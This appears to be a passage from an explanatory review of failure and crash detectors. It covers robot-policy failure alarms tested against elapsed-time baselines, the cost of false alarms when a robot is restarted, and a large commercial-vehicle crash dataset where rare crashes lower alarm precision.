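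To confirm the cause, the researchers ran 816 new simulated episodes with a single fixed policy. The clock scored 50 percent when successful and failed episodes lasted equally long, but 96.5 percent when they ended successful episodes at the moment of success.

A detector can legitimately use elapsed time, and a timer that warns an operator about a slow robot may be useful. But a timer doesn't need cameras, and its warning may come too late to help. Römer and colleagues' preferred measure gives less credit to later alarms. By that measure, the timer never did significantly better than FIPER, though one with an ideally chosen alarm time would have beaten FIPER on two tasks.

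Li and colleagues then tested how much a camera-based score adds to the information already available from the robot's position and commands. In 1,248 further episodes, it raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set beforehand as a useful gain. They conclude that nobody has yet shown vision to give a useful early warning in these tests. The audit didn't include the surgical study, where the average alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Such a short delay makes it less likely that the alarms tracked only elapsed time, but the study had no clock baseline.

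In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in simulated robot arms. All 262 failed runs ended at the 220-step time limit, so run length alone separated them perfectly from successful runs. One detector measured the time since the robot's hand last moved noticeably. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers scored only the early part of each run.

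### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping and restarting the robot after an alarm lowers the total cost. They set the cost of a restart at ten times that of a typical successful run. Between 11 and 14 percent of runs failed. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs before it cost more than having no detector.

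Real detectors could tolerate fewer false alarms because they missed some failures and caught others late. For one policy, the detector based on hand movement would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0 percent. Its threshold was set to give a rate of 5 percent, and the rate on new runs was 7.25 percent. In a harder setting where 34 percent of runs failed, a different detector saved a little.

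All these failures only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. How the robot responds to an alarm also matters. Of 66 failed runs by one policy, 14 had a point from which carrying on would succeed at least half the time, by the researchers' cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also let go, back away and try again.

### Learning from thousands of real crashes

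When failures are plentiful, researchers can train a detector on them directly. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo et al., 2026) provides recordings of 31,090 crashes and about 158,000 other events from 73,010 commercial vehicles in the United States. Each recording contains 16 seconds of motion data, and trained reviewers checked the events against dashcam video. The vehicles had human drivers, and the task is to recognise a crash that has already happened, which should be easier than predicting one.

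The simplest detector is a physical rule that scores each event by its peak horizontal acceleration. The researchers compared it with five neural networks using average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all sensitivity settings. On a test set where about 16 percent of events were crashes, the rule scored 89.6 percent and the two best networks scored about 97.5 percent. The three best networks beat the rule even when trained on 1 percent of the data, or about 200 crashes.

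The researchers then collected every harsh driving event, such as hard braking or a jolt, from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours in February 2026. Only 143 of the 735,000 events were crashes, or about one in 5,100. The best network's average precision fell to about 86 percent. Two of the three networks fell below 50 percent when trained on little data, worse than the physical rule.

The next table shows how many false alarms each detector raised in those two days when set to catch 108 of the 143 crashes.

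| Detector | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rule | 780 | 12% |
| Network trained on 1% of the data | 561 | 16% |
| Same network, 5% | 70 | 61% |
| Same network, all the data | 10 | 92% |

At this setting, the network trained on 1 percent of the data raised fewer false alarms than the rule. Its low average precision therefore comes from other settings, probably because some of its most confident alarms were wrong. The large improvement came with 5 percent of the data, or about 1,100 crashes. A network trained only on Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be close to the 1 percent case.

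The rule's 780 false alarms look bad only because crashes are so rare. If π is the share of events that are crashes, *r* the share of crashes caught and *f* the share of other events that cause an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The rule caught 75.5 percent of crashes and wrongly flagged 0.106 percent of other events. At those rates, 99 percent of its alarms would be real crashes if crashes made up 16 percent of events, as in the test set, but only 12 percent would be with 143 crashes in 735,000 events. The test set is harder than this comparison implies, because the researchers filled it with potholes, trailer couplings and other events that resemble crashes.

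The share of the surgical detector's alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are. In its test set, four runs in five were failures, and 306 of 308 alarms were real. If one run in a hundred failed and the detector kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 28 percent of its alarms would be real.

The counts from the road may also favour the networks, because reviewers found the 143 crashes by checking only the 1,000 events that the trained networks scored as most suspicious. If the physical rule flagged a crash that all the networks missed, that crash would count as a false alarm for the rule and would not count as a miss for any detector.
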